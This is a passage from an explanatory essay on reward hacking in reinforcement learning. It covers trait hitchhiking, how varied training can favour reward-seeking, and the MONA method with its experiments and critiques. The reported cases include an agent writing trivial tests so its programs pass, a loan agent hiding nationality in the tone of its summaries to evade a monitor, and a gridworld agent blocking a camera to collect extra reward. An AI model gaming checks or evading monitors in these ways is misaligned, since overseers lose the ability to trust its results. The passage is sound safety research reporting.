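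Moving the coin in some levels worked for CoinRun, but a similar change to the training tasks won't remove reward-seeking if a model develops it. On every task that developers add, the grader still determines the reward, so a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score as well as an honest one, and training won't favor the honest one.

### How a useless trait spreads

Selection among a model's answers follows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for language models. Let P(x) be the probability of an answer x, and let s(x) be 1 if the answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's prevalence is then

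T = Σ P(x)·s(x)

A training step changes each answer's probability by a factor ω(x), the new probability divided by the old one. These factors average 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The change in prevalence is therefore

ΔT = Σ P(x)·ω(x)·s(x) − Σ P(x)·s(x) = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it tend to become more likely, whether or not the trait contributed to the increase. The equation has a second term for traits that can change as the network changes even when the answer stays the same, such as a pattern of internal activity.

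If a small update raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage, A, then ω ≈ 1 + η·A, where η sets the size of the update, and

ΔT ≈ η·Cov(A, s) = η × (prevalence of the trait) × (average advantage of answers with the trait)

The last step works because advantages average zero. The AI company Reflection uses the same product of prevalence and average advantage in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), measured at the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts, to predict how behaviours will change. The product is zero for a trait that no answer has, which is Turner's point about the robot that never tampered with its counter.

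Suppose a model sometimes checks its arithmetic, which raises its chance of a right answer from 40% to 80%. It also sometimes ends with a cheerful remark, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. It happens to add the remark to three quarters of the answers it has checked and a sixth of the others. The average chance of a right answer is 56%, and the table shows one update with η = 0.5.

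| Type of answer | Share before | Chance of success | Advantage | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and remark | 30% | 80% | +0.24 | 33.6% |
| Check only | 10% | 80% | +0.24 | 11.2% |
| Remark only | 10% | 40% | −0.16 | 9.2% |
| Neither | 50% | 40% | −0.16 | 46.0% |

Checking rises from 40% of answers to 44.8%, and the useless remark rises from 40% to 42.8%. The equation gives the same 2.8-point rise for the remark, because answers that include it have an average advantage of 0.14, and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.028. GRPO can't separate the two traits when they appear together, because it gives every token in an answer the same credit. As training continues, nearly all answers will include a check, and three quarters of those will still end with the remark.

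Perfect credit assignment wouldn't prevent this. The remark comes after the check, when the answer is already right or wrong, so its advantage is exactly zero. Training therefore neither encourages nor discourages the remark directly, and it still spreads along with the checked answers it usually accompanies. A penalty on the remark would stop this, as Soubki and colleagues suggest for harmful traits, but only if someone has noticed the trait and can measure it.

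Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's guess, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained on guesses that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong guess in the tests, while models trained on guesses that were right 10% or 25% of the time hardly responded to wrong guesses. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always copying the guess.

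This is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the cheerful remark, because copying a guess that is usually right does earn reward. It is more like running to the end of a CoinRun level than like a useless trait reinforced alongside useful ones. The close agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. As the researchers point out, the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and doesn't forecast what training will do next.

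### Varied training favours general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

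A calculation shows why. Suppose each environment has a trick that works only there, while the general strategy of working out what the grader checks works equally well everywhere. At the start, each trick is 1,000 times as common in its own environment as the general strategy. Each update multiplies a successful strategy's weight by 1.01, and there is enough computation for 1,000 updates.

With two environments, each trick gets 500 updates and grows 145-fold. The general strategy gets all 1,000 updates and grows about 21,000-fold, but is still only a seventh as common as each trick. With ten environments, each trick gets 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold, so the general strategy ends up nearly eight times as common.

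*Physics of RL*, a post about a similar mathematical model, describes the same trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary at which it starts to dominate is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A comment on the post notes that the trade-off depends on whether an update in one environment strengthens the strategy in the others. This kind of calculation also assumes that a rare strategy appears often enough in the model's attempts for training to reinforce it.

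However, variety in training tasks doesn't favour reward-seeking over every alternative. Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it earns just as much reward wherever the grader accurately measures whether the model did what the user wanted. Reward-seeking earns more where the grader makes mistakes, because only a reward-seeker gains from them.

### Good traits and contained cheating

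If training can spread traits that nobody meant to reward, it may also spread good traits beyond the tasks used to train them. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers had rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction, in realistic situations from fields including health, science and education. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks and became more resistant to harmful prompts and to later training on bad behaviour. The researchers compared it with a model trained using the same amount of computation, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

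This is encouraging, but benchmarks are graded too, so a model that had learned that graders like truthfulness would also score well on most of them. The trained model's resistance to later harmful training is somewhat better evidence of a lasting change, since a pure reward-seeker should adapt quickly when the rewards change. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this directly by teaching copies of the model that its grader no longer values honesty.

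In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations, but evidence from Qi and colleagues in August 2026 suggests that learned cheating may stay within graded tasks. That would limit the immediate harm, but it could have two very different explanations. The model may have learned a narrow habit that only certain kinds of task trigger, or it may cheat wherever it believes a grader will reward cheating and have no reason to elsewhere. To tell these apart, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only whether the model believes its work will be graded.

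## MONA: training without credit from later steps

Ordinary training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. This is how an agent learns to fetch a key for a door it hasn't reached yet, but it can also teach an agent to prepare, early in a task, for a reward it won't deserve. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. It takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone, and it is hard to detect because each step can look harmless.

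Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives an action no credit for later rewards. Instead, an overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. For an action a in state s, the agent maximises the average of

ordinary training: r(s, a) + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests for correctness, and the tests then score the program. The agent can write thorough tests or trivial ones that almost any program would pass. Both kinds are correct and score 0.9, but the agent's programs pass only 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With γ = 1, the first action is worth:

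| First action | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

If the agent writes each kind half the time, ordinary training gives trivial tests an advantage of +0.2 and thorough tests −0.2. Under MONA both advantages are zero, so training favours neither. If the overseer rated thorough tests slightly higher, at 0.95, MONA would reinforce them, while ordinary training would still favour trivial tests, with a return of 1.9 against 1.55. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the cheat, as long as preparing for it doesn't look better than honest work.

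The overseer's approval replaces the next state's value, γ·v(s′), in the temporal-difference error. A critic learns that value from outcomes, so it would learn that trivial tests lead to high scores. The overseer has to judge the tests without seeing what they lead to, so the overseer now does the credit assignment.

How well MONA works depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the next state's value under that policy. If the approval comes from an expert's value function instead, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Marklund and colleagues warned against mixing value into the reward, but the danger in their example came from the agent collecting that value at every step. An agent that looked only one step ahead would leave their "means" state, worth 20, for the "end" state, worth 23.

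### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same feedback in each. The first was the programming task, in which they trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 problems. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower on tests the researchers had held back.

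In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received a reward of 1 for each decision that matched the data and −1 for each that didn't, so without using nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

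The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and received almost no penalties. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, more negatively than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

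In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a model to pass itself hidden signals, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

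The third environment was a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first. For the approval, they used the value function of a policy that pushed in only one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data the researchers released, an ordinarily trained network cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that cheated every time at the start of training, so it can remove cheating as well as keep agents from discovering it.

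Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made cheating more common. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training, most clearly in the loan task, where it reached about 0.4 out of 1. But in these environments the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. The experiments can't show how much performance MONA would lose when a surprising strategy is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would have taught the agent not to play it. For this reason, and because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking,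 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

They also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents sometimes tried colluding but never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

Calculating the approval from results would be easier. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

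This rules out methods such as VinePPO and Math-Shepherd, which judge a reasoning step by its results and so would credit a step that set up a successful cheat. Even a prediction market could reward such a step, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without anyone telling the overseer why.

In practice the overseer will often be a learned model, which makes mistakes. Heath tested such an overseer in the camera environment by training two classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating, and using the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the researchers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor result mainly to too little training, since this agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.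 The absence of cheating is therefore only weak evidence that the approval prevented it, because an agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned to cheat either. Heath's confirmation of the original result is also limited, because it relied on the released data rather than retraining the agents.

### Cheating in one step, and goals that outlast it

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, agents trained with MONA sometimes wrote programs that checked for each expected input and returned the matching answer, although a penalty for long programs discouraged this. The agent still gains from making an action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can judge one step more easily than a long plan, and that designers can make the steps smaller until this is true. Smaller steps give the agent less room to do harm, but the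 overseer has more of them to judge.

A short credit horizon may not limit what the agent pursues. Farquhar and colleagues proved that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. But this result is about the training objective, and CoinRun showed that an agent can pursue something that isn't in its objective. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that a MONA agent might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its future self to them. Training wouldn't reward this foresight directly, but it might favour agents that happened to have it.

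Long-range goals could come from pretraining, since people's writing is full of long-term plans. The reversed penalty in the loan task is a small example of an earlier habit surviving training that rewarded the opposite. Training on approval could also teach long-range goals. In the earlier theorem, an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model, but a MONA agent has to anticipate what the overseer thinks will help later. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument about an earlier version of MONA's idea in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). An agent that predicts its overseer well will probably form expectations about the future, because the overseer's judgement depends on them. If the agent comes to care about that future, this will usually help it win approval, so training may strengthen its long-range goals. Those goals might conflict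 with approval only in a new situation, perhaps too late for training to correct them.

### Incentives from an outer loop

Developers can also bring back long-range incentives by the way they select agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action:

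| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. Agents with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time, and those trained by REINFORCE almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but agents that happened to cooperate earned more reward over time and so were copied more often. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

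Q-learning with γ = 0 also failed in three of five runs, even without an outer loop, with the agents cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. They failed because they credited the current action with reward caused by the previous one. An agent that tends to repeat its last action usually gets 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperating can look as good as defecting or better.

To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of the simple tests. It did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and by more.

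Something similar could happen with MONA if a company trained several models and released the one with the best results on long projects. If some of those results came from multi-step cheating, the company would be selecting for cheating. A single choice selects fairly weakly, since picking the best of 16 models, for example, provides at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, but population-based training repeats the choice many times.

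### Whether a short-sighted agent can be useful

Byrnes's main objection is that an agent trained this way probably couldn't do anything significant, though he agrees that the method would avoid reinforcing small, unnoticed attempts to gain power. He compares the agent, which has no stake in whether its project succeeds, to an employee who believes that the world will end as they send each email and that only their boss's opinion of the email will count.

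His first reason is that the overseer lacks context. Suppose an agent designing an aircraft proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. This may be the right question, but to recognise that it is more useful than thousands of similar ones, the overseer might have to repeat much of the design work. His second reason is that the overseer can't tell what information the agent needs. If an agent proposes buying a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule, the overseer can't tell whether the agent really is unsure. Training would then favour purchases that look informative to the overseer over those that resolve the agent's uncertainty. Like Farquhar and colleagues, Byrnes expects the agent to miss good moves that people don't understand.

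In the discussion below the blog post, the MONA researchers replied that an overseer's mistakes needn't make an agent useless. An agent booking a restaurant might open the menu by mistake, but the overseer would see this and approve of going back. They would also let the overseer see each action's immediate result. Judging an action is often easier than thinking of a good one, so an agent can become better than its overseer at finding good actions. In both language-model experiments, the MONA agent improved on the measure the researchers actually cared about. Another suggestion was to have AI systems debate which of two steps is better, to help a human overseer follow a long project.

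The replies answer the claim that MONA agents would be useless better than the claim that the agents would be uncompetitive. Two-step tasks can't test whether an overseer loses track after hundreds of steps. The proof that MONA can match the best policy doesn't help either, because it assumes that the overseer already knows the value of every next state, and Byrnes doubts this. He also based his estimate of how uncompetitive MONA agents would be on future systems that learn mostly by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do, and warned that it might not apply to language models. A model that has already learned from pretraining how to run a project needs less from its overseer.

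Byrnes and Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, returned to the subject in 2025. Shah pointed out that ordinary training also credits an action only with results from a limited period. That period was then short, so seizing power would rarely bring reward in time. This protection would weaken if companies trained agents on projects lasting months. Shah also argued that the risk of accidental long-term goals shows only that MONA might fail, and Byrnes agreed. But Byrnes doubted that the length of training episodes would limit how far ahead a more brain-like AI planned, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who was pursuing a 30-year career plan.
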